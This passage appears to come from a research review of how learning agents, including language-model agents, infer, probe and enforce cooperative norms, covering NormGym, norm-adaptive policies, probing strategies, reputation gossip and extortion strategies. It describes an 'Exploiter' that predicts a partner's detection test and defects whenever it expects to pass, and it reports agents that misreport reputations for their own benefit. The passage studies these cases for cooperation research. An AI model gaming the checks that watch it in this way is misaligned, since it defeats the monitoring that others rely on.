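| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human result for each norm | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88 | 88 |

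The strongest model succeeded a little over half the time. The tasks themselves were easy for it, and it reached 95.7% of the goals in the familiar layout. Four smaller open models had joint success rates between 0% and 3.3%, but they also reached at most half of their goals, so their scores are weak evidence about norm learning.

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its score from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its earlier failures came from not inferring the norm rather than from not following it. Even when told the norm, it failed 9.3% of tests.

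Li and colleagues report the best human result for each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so each norm had about four attempts. Taking the best of four attempts would also improve a model's result. The human figure shows that people can solve most of the tasks, which is all Li and colleagues claim, but it does not show how far the models fall short of a typical person.

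#### What the models learned from

The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then barely changed, although the models kept breaking norms and seeing the consequences. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after watching others comply. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching and their own mistakes.

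In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol assumed that agents must keep more than six squares away from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, it observed other agents make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without being sanctioned. It kept the assumption until it was itself penalized for something else. NormGym sanctions every violation immediately, so any one of those moves was enough to rule the assumption out.

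The set-up may explain part of this weakness, since the permanent record lists violations but not acts of compliance, which drop out of view after ten steps. It can't explain all of it, because in that run roughly 30 unpunished moves, about three per step, were in view at any time. The record also includes other agents' violations, and the models still learned less from those than from their own.

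An agent that learns mainly from its own violations has to break a rule to discover it. This does little harm when the rule is about the shape of a queue, but if the rule protects a shared resource, every newcomer will damage the resource while learning the rule.

Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol was only imitating its neighbours. For the eight norms on which it had a perfect score, they also gave all the other agents the same irrelevant habit. The model never treated the habit as the norm, and it kept its perfect score on six of the eight. This is reasonable evidence against simple imitation, though only for norms the model had already mastered.

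Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it both to choose permissible actions and to judge other agents' actions raised joint success from 0% to 13.7%, or seven tests out of 51. Training on actions alone gave 2.0%, and training on judgments alone gave 0%. Learning to judge others, a skill enforcers need, seems to have helped with compliance too, but combined training succeeded on only six more tests than training on actions alone. Even after training, the model barely revised its beliefs when it watched others.

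#### A community that cannot change its mind

Every agent in NormGym except the newcomer follows a script, and the environment issues sanctions automatically. This means no agent has to decide whether punishing is worthwhile, and the others keep following the norm however often the newcomer cheats. A high score therefore shows that a newcomer can learn what a group requires. It provides no evidence that the group is committed to the norm, or that the group would keep following it if punishing others lowered an agent's own reward or if several newcomers ignored the norm together.

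Keeping the community fixed is a sensible simplification for a test of newcomers, because if the community could change, it might be the cause of a failure. But this leaves out whether anyone still enforces the rule, which real newcomers need to know. A new villager, for example, would want to know this before giving up a good catch on Sundays.

### What silly rules can tell a newcomer

Pointless rules may help show whether a newcomer can learn a group's cooperative norm. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) define a "silly rule" as one with no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, unlike important rules such as those against doing harm. They argue that silly rules make a group's enforcement easier to observe.

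A newcomer can struggle to see how a group enforces its important rules because people seldom break them. Suppose somebody breaks an important rule in one encounter out of 100. A newcomer who watches 20 encounters has only an 18% chance of seeing a violation and how the group responds. If the group also has a dress code that somebody breaks in one encounter out of ten, the chance of seeing a violation of either rule, and whether anyone objects, rises to 90%.

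Breaking a silly rule, such as a dress code, is a harmless way to test whether a group retaliates or cooperates unconditionally. But the test works only if the people who enforce the dress code would also act against a thief, and a group could easily enforce one rule without the other.

Silly rules also burden members, who have to comply with them, watch for violations and punish offenders, and get nothing directly in return. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) reports simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which silly rules helped when this burden was small enough. Groups that had them were better at keeping their members after a shock to people's confidence that the group could enforce its important rules.

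*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* extends the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry helped these agents learn to punish and comply more reliably. A likely reason is that punishing looks much the same whichever rule an agent has broken, so more violations give agents more chances to practice it.

NormGym also uses silly norms, but only to rule out prior knowledge. *Reading the Room* takes the same approach with 48 norms for written text. In one example, a model has to discover from a community's debate that members must write more than 400 words. Neither test measures whether silly rules help a newcomer judge how strongly a group enforces its rules. Measuring this would require communities that differ in how reliably they punish violations.

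### Groups with rival cooperative norms

A newcomer may already have a cooperative norm that conflicts with the group's. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. In the paper's version, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1 if both choose Bach. Each gets 2 if both choose Stravinsky, and neither gets anything if they choose differently.

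Both joint choices are cooperative, but they follow different principles. Bach gives the larger total, 5 compared with 4, while Stravinsky gives the worse-off player 2 instead of 1. Tossing a coin between them can also be justified, since it gives the highest product of average payoffs, 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. If player 1 learned to maximise the total and player 2 learned to protect the worse-off player, they will choose different concerts every time and earn nothing, although neither is trying to exploit the other.

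Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. The agents typically cooperated in games where only one outcome counts as cooperation, such as the prisoner's dilemma. In games like Bach or Stravinsky, they did much worse if they had learned different principles.

The failure was clearest in a game where two players collect coins on a grid. They can pick up a "cooperation" coin only by stepping on it together, and the coin benefits one player more than the other. Each player can also pick up "disagreement" coins of its own colour without the other's help. An agent that cares about equality expects the disadvantaged player to take some disagreement coins as compensation, but an agent that maximises the total payoff treats this as cheating and punishes it.

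#### Policies that can switch norms

Stastny and colleagues designed "norm-adaptive" policies, which accept more than one principle. When its partner departs from the expected behaviour, a norm-adaptive agent first checks whether the partner is following another principle on the agent's list. If so, the agent picks again from the list until the two agree. It punishes only behaviour that no principle on the list would justify.

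A pair's score in the coin game was 0 if cooperation failed and 1 if the pair did as well as possible by one of the two principles. When the first agent always maximised the total and the second always sought equality, the pair scored 0.12. The score rose to 0.69 if only the second agent was norm-adaptive, and to 0.91 if only the first was or if both were. When the agents swapped principles, the pair scored 0.92 even though neither was norm-adaptive, presumably because each was then following the principle that favoured the other. Disagreement over principles therefore seems to harm cooperation most when each agent follows the principle that favours itself.

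#### The price of flexibility

A flexible agent gives way to a stubborn one. In the concert game, if player 2 always chooses Stravinsky, a flexible player 1 ends up with 2 a round instead of the 4 it could have had with a more accommodating partner. Player 1 was right to adapt, because it would otherwise have got nothing. But player 2 gains by refusing to adapt, and if both players refuse, they get nothing.

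Stastny and colleagues argue that no policy can avoid this trade-off entirely. Suppose each player's policy is stable within its own norm, meaning a partner can't gain by departing from that norm. Then player 1 can earn at most 2 against a partner committed to Stravinsky, which is what it would get by joining in, and player 2 can earn at most 1 against a partner committed to Bach. For either player to earn more, at least one policy has to reward a partner for departing from the norm that policy prefers, and a partner can exploit that.

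Choosing principles carefully limits the damage. In an example from Stastny and colleagues, one agreement pays the players 15 and 10 and another pays 1 and 11. No principle that treats the players alike would favour the second agreement, so a norm-adaptive agent can safely treat a partner that insists on it as a cheat. This judgment was easier in the experiments than it would often be in practice, because each agent knew its partner's payoffs and had a short list of principles written by the researchers. A newcomer that has to guess what its partners want could mistake a selfish demand for a different idea of fairness.

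### When language-model agents write their own norms

A group can also settle such disagreements by voting. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), groups of language-model agents manage a shared stock of fish. In each round, an agent decides how hard to fish, eats a fixed amount, and may give up some of its own payoff to punish another agent. It also sees how some of the others have done and can imitate those who did well. Then each agent proposes a norm in a sentence or so, and the group votes on which one to adopt for the next round.

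Nobody tells the agents how their catch affects the stock. After each round the fish multiply according to

next stock = R + rR(1 − R/K)

where R is what the agents left, K is the most the lake can hold, and r is the growth rate. Gupta and colleagues used a harsh environment with r = 0.2 and a rich one with r = 0.6. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

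Gupta and colleagues removed imitation, voting or both to find out what kept the groups going, using three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B). Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 17.6 for imitation alone and 27.1 for voting alone. They report that voting alone sometimes worked better than voting and imitation together, particularly in groups whose agents had started with selfish instructions. They suggest that imitation spreads overfishing because agents copy whoever has just had a large catch.

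The benefit of voting depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups of the other two models averaged 32.3. All three models are now old, so the differences between them matter less than the finding that a shared written norm can do more than imitation. The agents could punish each other in every version, so the comparison does not show how much the norm depended on enforcement. In a separate simulation with simple rule-based agents, cooperation declined faster after Gupta and colleagues turned off punishment.

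A group could agree on a norm that worked badly. Groups of Claude Sonnet 4 agents agreed closely about what the norm should be, but in the rich environment they usually lasted only about 30 rounds. DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit, after adjusting their fishing targets early and cautiously raising them later. Smaller models that began with altruistic instructions, such as preserving the lake for future generations, sometimes caught too little in the rich environment and starved.

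No agent joined these groups partway through, and Gupta and colleagues leave groups with changing membership to future work. A newcomer would have an easier start than in NormGym, because it could read the current norm instead of inferring it. It would still have to find out whether the others obeyed the norm, and whether an agent that obeyed it could catch enough to eat.

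## How can agents inside a population test one another?

An experimenter can freeze a group, add an exploiter, and start again if the test does damage, but an agent inside the group has to test its partners while it plays with them. It can watch them, but it may learn little if everyone is cooperating. It can also defect once to see whether a partner retaliates, but the partner may keep retaliating long after the agent has found out.

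### The price of a probe

David Gladstein entered a program called TESTER in Axelrod's second tournament, which Knight and colleagues later re-ran. Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second* describes its rule. TESTER defects in the first round. If the partner ever defects, it "apologises" by cooperating and then plays tit-for-tat (TFT) for the rest of the game. Otherwise, it cooperates twice and then alternates between defecting and cooperating.

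The table shows what this rule earns in a donation game of exactly ten rounds with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Partner | Partner's response to the probe | TESTER earns | TFT would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | keeps cooperating | 25 | 20 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | keeps cooperating | 25 | 20 |
| TFT | defects once | 18 | 20 |
| Cooperates until the first defection, then never again | defects in every later round | 1 | 20 |
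| ALLD | defects, as it would have anyway | −1 | −1 |

Probing raises an agent's score by 5 with an ALLC partner and lowers it by 2 with a TFT partner, so in a mixture of the two it raises the average score if more than two partners in seven play ALLC. Partners that never forgive change this threshold, because probing one lowers the agent's score by 19. Probing also harms partners that have done nothing wrong, since the TFT player, like the prober, ends with 18.

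TESTER came 46th of the 63 entries, plausibly because too many of the others retaliated. Craig Feathers's Tranquilizer, which probes later, came 27th. It usually cooperates for the first dozen or two moves before defecting, and it defects more often if its partner keeps cooperating. While its average score stays high, it never defects twice in a row or more than a quarter of the time. The two programs differ in too many ways for their rankings to show that late probing is better.

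Probers could still be useful to a population. In a TFT population, permanent defectors can invade only once ALLC has drifted to about 63% of the population, but TESTER does better than the residents once ALLC reaches about 29%. An ALLC player scores only 5 against each TESTER, while a TFT player scores 18, so probers would start to reduce ALLC's share well before permanent defectors could invade.

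### Trying out one's own options

An agent can also test its own options. In *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2020), an agent reconsidering its behaviour tries each action k times, each time against a newly drawn opponent. It then adopts the action with the highest average payoff. The agent never knowingly meets the same opponent again, so nobody can retaliate, but it also learns nothing about any particular partner.

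If agents try each action once and adopt whichever earned more, everyone ends up defecting. Suppose a share x of the population cooperates in a one-round donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. An agent earns 2 by cooperating with a cooperator and −1 by cooperating with a defector, while defecting earns 3 or 0 respectively. Cooperation looks better only if the agent met a cooperator when it cooperated and a defector when it defected. This happens with probability x(1 − x), which is always less than x, so fewer agents adopt cooperation than currently practise it.

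If an agent tries cooperating twice and defecting twice, cooperation looks better whenever the cooperating trials meet more cooperators than the defecting trials do. If the cooperating trials meet one cooperator and the defecting trials meet none, cooperating earns 2 − 1 = 1 in total and defecting earns nothing. When the share of cooperators, x, is small, the chance of meeting at least one in two trials is nearly 2x, so the share of agents that choose cooperation is also nearly 2x.

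| Share cooperating now | Share choosing cooperation, k = 1 | Share choosing cooperation, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 16% |
| 28% | 20% | 28% |
| 50% | 25% | 31% |
| 90% | 9% | 16% |

With k = 2, the population settles at about 28% cooperation from any starting point that includes some cooperators. Arigapudi and colleagues show that for k greater than 1, a state with between 28% and 50% cooperation is globally stable, as long as the gains from defection are not too large. The upper limit is 50% because, if those gains were close to zero, the two actions would be about equally likely to come out ahead, and more trials would make ties rarer, so cooperation would win nearly half the time.

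The condition on the gains matters because one extra meeting with a cooperator must make up for the cost of cooperating in all k trials, so b must exceed kc. With b = 3 and c = 1, this holds for two trials but not for four. After four trials of each action, cooperation looks better only if the agent met at least two more cooperators when cooperating than when defecting, which happens too rarely to sustain any cooperation. The better information from more trials can therefore destroy cooperation that depended on small samples.

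These agents cooperate because they mistake luck in which opponents they meet for a benefit of cooperating. Each would earn 1 more per round by defecting, so the population fails the test that defecting should not benefit an agent. But its cooperation passes the test of lasting under further learning, since a stable share of the agents still cooperates while they all keep revising their choices.

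### Learning tit-for-tat

TESTER switches to TFT after any defection by its partner. Learning agents need a more careful rule, because a partner that is learning to cooperate will sometimes defect while it explores. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché designed "learning tit-for-tat" (L-TFT) for this situation. An L-TFT agent tests whether its counterpart's moves fit a cooperative learning algorithm, meaning one that learns to maximise the two players' total reward, and punishes the counterpart if they don't.

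The agent keeps two models of its counterpart. In the cooperative model, the counterpart is learning to maximise the total payoff and deviates only through random exploration. The other model is flexible and fits whatever the counterpart has been doing. After each episode of 20 rounds, the agent compares how probable the recent moves are under each model. To allow for luck, it resamples the results many times and calculates the share of resamples in which the flexible model does better. If that share reaches a cutoff q, the agent concludes that its counterpart is defecting and punishes it for one episode.

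In an invented example, the counterpart defected 3 times in the last 20 rounds. The cooperative model has a 5% rate of accidental defection, while the flexible model's estimated defection rate is 15%. The flexible model fits these rounds better, but it would fit better in only about 59% of the resamples. That is enough for an agent with a threshold of q = 0.55 to punish, but not for one with q = 0.95.

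Either agent could make a mistake. A cooperative learner that explores 5% of the time has about an 8% chance of defecting at least three times in 20 rounds, and the strict agent would then wrongly punish it. A counterpart that deliberately defects 15% of the time would probably go undetected by the lenient agent for a long time, because the flexible model would need about 800 rounds of evidence to win 95% of the resamples.

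Clifton and Riché also built an "Exploiter" that runs the L-TFT test on its own behaviour, using a guess at the test's cutoff. It acts selfishly when it predicts that it will still pass the test, and cooperates otherwise. The table shows average rewards per round in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. The games lasted 4,000 rounds, and the standard errors are at most 0.1.

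| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict L-TFT (q = 0.55) with strict L-TFT | −1.28 | −1.20 |
| Lenient L-TFT (q = 0.95) with lenient L-TFT | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Strict L-TFT with lenient L-TFT | −0.98 | −1.38 |
| Lenient L-TFT with an Exploiter that expects q = 0.95 | −1.41 | −0.98 |
| Strict L-TFT with the same Exploiter | −0.91 | −1.81 |

Two strict agents did slightly worse than two lenient ones, as expected if strict agents raise false alarms, although the difference is small compared with the uncertainty. The harm from missed defections was clearer. When the Exploiter played a lenient agent, it gained and the lenient agent lost, but the Exploiter did very badly when it wrongly assumed that a strict agent was lenient.

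The strict agent also earned more than its lenient partner. L-TFT agents announce when they are punishing, and an agent that is being punished doesn't punish back. This prevents endless reprisals, but it also lets an agent that wrongly accuses its partner defect for an episode while the partner keeps cooperating. Each side therefore has a reason to be too suspicious. An exploiter could deliberately announce a false punishment whenever it wanted to defect, though the tested Exploiter was not designed to do this.

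Clifton and Riché then asked which agents two self-interested owners would choose. One owner could choose only the cutoff of an L-TFT agent, while the other could also choose an Exploiter. In the only equilibrium, the first owner picked the lenient agent 88% of the time and the strict one otherwise. The second picked the strict L-TFT agent 88% of the time and the Exploiter set up for a lenient opponent otherwise. Some exploitation therefore still occurred in games of this length, but every pairing had reached mutual cooperation by the last ten episodes.

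This is good evidence that a statistical test can deter the exploiter it was designed to face. The test depends on each agent knowing the other's rewards, which Clifton and Riché call perhaps their most restrictive assumption. Without that knowledge, an agent couldn't work out what a cooperative counterpart would do.

### Inferring what a partner values

The same defection can be an attack or a justified response to one. In 2025, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, introduced an agent that tries to tell the two apart. This "Bayesian Reciprocator" values another player's payoff in proportion to its belief that the other player has the same values:

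value of an action = own payoff + (belief that the partner is of the same type) × (partner's payoff)

With several partners, the agent adds a term for each. In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, it cooperates if its belief is above one third. Its belief starts at 50%, so it begins by cooperating.

Suppose Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator, and Alice might be a Reciprocator too, a selfish player who cares only about her own payoff, or an altruist who always values everyone's payoff equally. Bob gives the selfish and altruistic types a probability of 25% each, and players make the wrong move by accident 2.5% of the time. If Alice refuses to help at her first opportunity, Bob's belief that she is a Reciprocator falls to about 5%, and he stops helping her. But if Bob had refused first, a Reciprocator in Alice's position would also refuse. Her refusal would then raise Bob's belief to about 66%,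 because only an altruist would be unlikely to refuse.

To make this inference, Bob has to consider what Alice believes about him. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs by having each pair of players reason from the events both have seen. Weis and colleagues' sequence models also infer a partner's strategy, but they learned to do so, whereas the Bayesian Reciprocator has the method built in.

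Once a Reciprocator is sure that a partner is an unconditional altruist, its belief that the partner shares its type falls towards zero, and it stops valuing the partner's payoff. It takes longer to recognise an altruist than a selfish player, because altruists and Reciprocators both cooperate at first. Recognition is faster when all players can watch each other, since altruists keep helping players known to be selfish. Exploiting altruists should also make it harder for unconditional cooperators to drift into a population of Reciprocators.

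#### The evolutionary competition

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues first ran the three types against one another in a population of ten, where successful types spread and mutation reintroduced the others. The payoffs and available actions changed in every interaction, so agents could not directly apply a rule such as "copy the last move". With an error rate of 2.5%, selfish players did best when each pair interacted once or twice, and Reciprocators were the most common type from three interactions onward. With nine interactions, Reciprocators outcompeted selfish players at error rates below 30%.

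Reciprocators also did well when no pair met twice, as long as others could observe their interactions. Cooperation survived even when more than 20% of moves were accidental, but selfish players took over once observers misperceived at least 7.5% of actions. Misperception does more damage because each observer assumes that the others saw the same thing, so their beliefs about one another diverge without anyone noticing.

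In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Bayesian Reciprocator's competitors included always cooperate, always defect (ALLD), tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. Without the Reciprocator, ALLD was the most common strategy unless games were long and errors rare, or the benefit of cooperation was large compared with its cost. Adding the Reciprocator allowed cooperation to survive with more errors and smaller benefits, and the Reciprocator was the most common strategy under nearly all the conditions tested. ALLD still won when games were very short or errors very frequent.

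These results show that inferring motives can help a strategy spread, but the inference was easier than usual because the Reciprocator never faced a type of player that its starting beliefs did not cover. García and van Veelen's proof also still applies, so the Reciprocator being common over the long run does not mean that nothing could invade it.

### Learning whom to trust from gossip

Agents can share the work of testing by telling one another what they have seen. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to do this with a method called COOPER. Each agent gives every other agent a reputation score between −1 and 1. It adjusts the scores after hearing its neighbours' opinions, chooses a move, and then adjusts its partner's score again based on their last two encounters. The agents use their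 rewards in the game to learn how to assign scores and how to act on them, without being told what a high score means.

In one experiment, a COOPER agent joined nine agents that defected unless their partner's reputation was above 0.5. Reputations started at 0, and each act of cooperation raised an agent's reputation with its partner by 0.25. Leaving gossip aside, the COOPER agent had to cooperate three times with a partner before that partner would cooperate in return. It learned to do this, and its good reputation spread. When it had many neighbours, the other agents also began to cooperate with one another. This reverses TESTER's probe, since the COOPER agent discovers a conditional cooperator by cooperating first.

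Ten COOPER agents that learned together, with a few of them much better connected than the rest, cooperated 72.6% of the time. Removing gossip reduced cooperation, and removing the agents' own experience of their partners prevented it altogether. So gossip is useful only if an agent has direct evidence to pass on. When Song and colleagues let agents misreport reputations for their own benefit, cooperation fell to 47%. Groups of 30 and 60 agents given the same amount of training also cooperated less, at 39.8% and 33.6% respectively. Song and colleagues suspect that information travels too slowly in large networks because it has to pass through more agents.

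#### A norm that a defector could exploit

When all ten agents could gossip with one another, they learned an odd norm. They tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with, and to cooperate with partners they had just defected against. Two such agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, each earns 0.2 in one round and nothing in the next, or 0.1 on average.

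Song and colleagues argue that this is a Nash equilibrium. In their example, an agent that defects when it should cooperate earns 0.5, then loses 0.3 in the next round while its partner defects, which leaves it with the same 0.2 it would have earned by following the norm. But they consider only this one brief deviation. Under the simplified rule in their example, an agent's next move depends only on its own last move, so a permanent defector would earn 0.5 every second round. That averages 0.25 per round, two and a half times what it would get by following the norm. Gossip might expose such a defector in the full system, but the two-player argument doesn't show that it would.

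The 72.6% cooperation rate came from a different network, where the less connected agents learned a more cooperative pattern. The example still shows that agents can agree on who deserves cooperation and be wrong about what protects them, so agents that have learned to judge one another still need to be tested against an exploiter.

### How many observations are enough?

An observer can't tell two types of agent apart from behaviour they share, however often it sees that behaviour. Suppose a population contains unconditional cooperators and discriminators, who help only partners with a good reputation. Both types help partners with a good reputation, so only their interactions with partners who have a bad reputation can distinguish them. If one partner in ten has a bad reputation, a single interaction has a 10% chance of being informative. An observer that sees ten interactions has a 65%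 chance of seeing at least one informative interaction, and an observer that sees 100 is almost certain to see several.

In *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos studied this problem in a simulated population of 100 players. The players were unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors or discriminators, and they tended to copy those who earned more. The learning agent was a central authority, not a player. It watched a sample of interactions and then chose the rule all players would use to judge one another. It could see who had helped whom and the recipients' reputations, but not the players' strategies. Its reward was the population's cooperation rate.

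Pires and colleagues varied the number of interactions an agent saw, from 1 to 1,000, before each time it chose the population's rule for assigning reputations. With one observation, the agent's beliefs were spread over many very different populations, and it promoted cooperation about as well as an authority that chose rules at random. Cooperation generally rose with more observations, though not at every step. With 1,000, the agent could guide the population to cooperation from a much wider range of starting points. But extra observations made no difference when nearly everyone was an unconditional cooperator or defector, because neither type responds to reputation, so changing the rule cannot change what they do.

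The number of interactions an observer must see before its beliefs are good enough to support cooperation depends on the mix of strategies and the rule already in force, because both affect which interactions it sees. The Bayesian Reciprocator often identified a selfish partner after a few interactions, but it only had to decide which of a few types a single player belonged to. The central authority had to estimate how many of 100 players followed each strategy while those numbers kept changing.

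Even with 1,000 observations, the learning agent did worse than an authority that always applied one of two fixed rules. "Image scoring" counts cooperation as good and defection as bad, while "stern judging" counts it as good to help those in good standing and to refuse help to those in bad standing. In these simulations, a sound rule that everyone applied consistently worked better than repeated attempts to work out which strategy each agent was playing. Pires and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and better training might close the gap.

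## How do fixed strategies shape agents that learn?

Fixed rules for judging players worked well in the simulations by Pires and colleagues, and a player's fixed strategy can have a similar effect. A learner whose partner never changes strategy gets the same results from the same behaviour every time, so it can find out which behaviour works best. Whether that behaviour is cooperation depends on the partner's strategy.

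When the partner plays a reactive strategy (p, q), each time the learner cooperates it loses c and raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round from q to p. The partner's cooperation is worth b, so the learner gains br − c on average, where r = p − q is the partner's degree of reciprocity. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperating with a partner that always cooperates (ALLC, r = 0) loses 1 each time, so a learner will come to defect. Cooperating with a tit-for-tat (TFT) partner (r = 1) gains 2. If the partner forgives two defections in three, r is one third and the gain is zero, so the learner has no difference in payoff to learn from.

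### Tit-for-tat as a teacher

In *Learning through probing*, Anastassacos and Musolesi (2018) trained Q-learning agents against fixed strategies, using the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

The same learning method produced very different behavior with different partners. Against TFT, an agent that could see the last four rounds scored 300 in 100 rounds, the same total as if both players had cooperated every time. Against a program called Sneaky, it scored 392. Sneaky defects if its partner has just cooperated three times in a row or has defected more often than it has cooperated. A partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting avoids both conditions and scores an average of 4 a round, or about 400 in 100 rounds, so the agent had evidently learned to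 cheat in roughly this way.

Two Q-learners that played only each other learned to defect. Anastassacos and Musolesi then added tit-for-tat (TFT) agents to the group and matched everyone at random for 20 rounds at a time. The learners did much better with one TFT agent present, and with two, both learned to cooperate consistently.

A rough calculation shows why so few TFT agents were enough. Suppose the other learner always defects. Over 20 rounds, a learner that always cooperates earns 60 from a TFT agent and nothing from the defector, while a learner that always defects earns 24 from the TFT agent and 20 from the defector. Always cooperating earns more once more than 36% of the learner's matches are with TFT agents. One TFT agent raises that share to half, and two raise it to two thirds.

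TFT partners reward cooperation, but they give a learner no incentive to retaliate, because it earns as much among them by always cooperating as by playing TFT itself. ALLC can drift into a TFT population for the same reason. The learners may therefore have become cooperative without becoming hard to exploit. When Anastassacos and Musolesi put Sneaky in the group, one learner became somewhat cooperative but earned almost nothing, while the other mostly defected. Adding two TFT agents reduced the defection, but one learner still exploited the other.

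Punisher, a program that also retaliates, did not reliably get the learners to cooperate, which surprised Anastassacos and Musolesi. The timing of the punishment may explain why. TFT responds to each move in the next round, so a learner that goes back to cooperating soon benefits. Punisher keeps defecting for longer the more its partner has defected. A learner that is still experimenting will have defected a lot, so it will find that cooperating during the long punishment earns nothing.

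The learning method also mattered, since agents that tried to predict their opponent's next move did not learn to cooperate with each other in these groups. The TFT agents stayed in the group throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether the Q-learners would have kept cooperating without them.

### A conforming minority

TFT agents made up half of the most cooperative group, and they could always see what their partners had done. Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, simulated groups in which about half of all actions went unseen. An agent that cooperates pays c to produce a larger benefit, which the group shares among all members it has not caught defecting. Let B be the share each of them received in the last round. An agent cooperates if

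(its chance of being seen) × B ≥ (1 − π) × c

where π is its propensity to cooperate. With B = 2 and c = 1, an agent with π = 0 cooperates only when its chance of being seen is at least 50%. At π = 0.5 it cooperates when the chance is at least 25%, and at π = 1 it cooperates even when nobody is watching.

Norm internalisers gradually raise π towards 1 when most of their group cooperates and lower it towards 0 otherwise. They therefore conform to their group rather than play a fixed strategy, and they comply when unobserved only if the group is cooperative. Some of the other agents never change π, and the rest move it in whichever direction gives them the higher payoff. Agents that do well leave more offspring, and groups compete with one another.

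Norm internalisers started as 2% of the population and could die out. For comparison, Odouard and colleagues ran simulations with the same number of unconditional cooperators instead. When cooperation produced about 3 to 3.5 times what the cooperator gave up, the runs with norm internalisers usually had at least twice as much cooperation as the comparison runs, not counting the 5% that came from random errors. Where norm internalisers made the most difference, they averaged only about 10% of the population, and most of the extra cooperation came from other agents.

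The decision rule suggests how this could happen. In a group where most members cooperate, norm internalisers cooperate even when unseen, which raises B and gives every other agent more to lose by being caught. In a group where most defect, they defect too, so they push each group towards either full cooperation or full defection. Competition between groups may then favour the cooperative ones. In a version of the model where groups were placed on a map, norm internalisers also shortened the worst slumps, cutting from 33% to 3% the chance that a round of low cooperation belonged to a slump of more than 3,000 rounds.

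In the comparison runs, a few unconditional cooperators did not have the same effect. The effect of norm internalisers also depended on the payoffs. With smaller benefits, cooperation hardly ever appeared, and with larger ones it appeared without any norm internalisers. Every run included competition between groups, so the result may not hold for a single group.

### Extortion

A fixed strategy can make cooperation pay for a learner and still keep most of the gain. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player, X, can tie its payoff to that of another player, Y, whatever Y does. Call the amount by which a player's average payoff exceeds the payoff for mutual defection its surplus. An extortion strategy ensures that

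X's surplus = χ × Y's surplus

where X chooses the extortion factor χ, which is greater than 1. If χ is 3, X gains three points for every point that Y gains.

X needs to remember only the last round. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) give a short proof in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, based on the fact that, in the long run, X must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back. For each possible outcome of a round, X calculates its own surplus minus χ times Y's, and makes its chance of switching proportional to the size of that number. In the table, χ is 3, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each number is divided by 26 to give the chance of switching.

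| Last round | X's surplus | Y's surplus | X's minus 3 × Y's | X's chance of switching | X's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 4/26 | 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 | 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number is negative after the outcomes in which X cooperated and positive after the one in which only Y did. Switches in the two directions balance over a long game, so the number averages zero. X's average surplus must therefore be exactly three times Y's. Y can affect how often each outcome occurs but cannot change this ratio.

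If Y always cooperates, X switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 4/26 and back with probability 7/26. In the long run, X therefore cooperates in an average of 7 out of 11 rounds. Y gets 3 in those seven rounds and 0 in the other four, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. X gets 3 in the seven rounds and 5 in the other four, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. Y's surplus is 0.91 and X's is 2.73, three times as large.

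Press and Dyson call the wider family zero-determinant strategies because their proof sets a determinant to zero. TFT is the fair case, χ = 1. The family also includes "equalisers", which fix Y's payoff at a chosen level whatever Y does. One equaliser is the strategy that forgives two defections in three, from which a learner had nothing to learn.

#### Why a learner gives in

Against a fixed extortioner X, Y can raise its own payoff only by raising X's by three times as much. The table shows the average payoffs when Y cooperates at random a given share of the time.

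| Y cooperates | Y earns | X earns |
|---|---|---|
| never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
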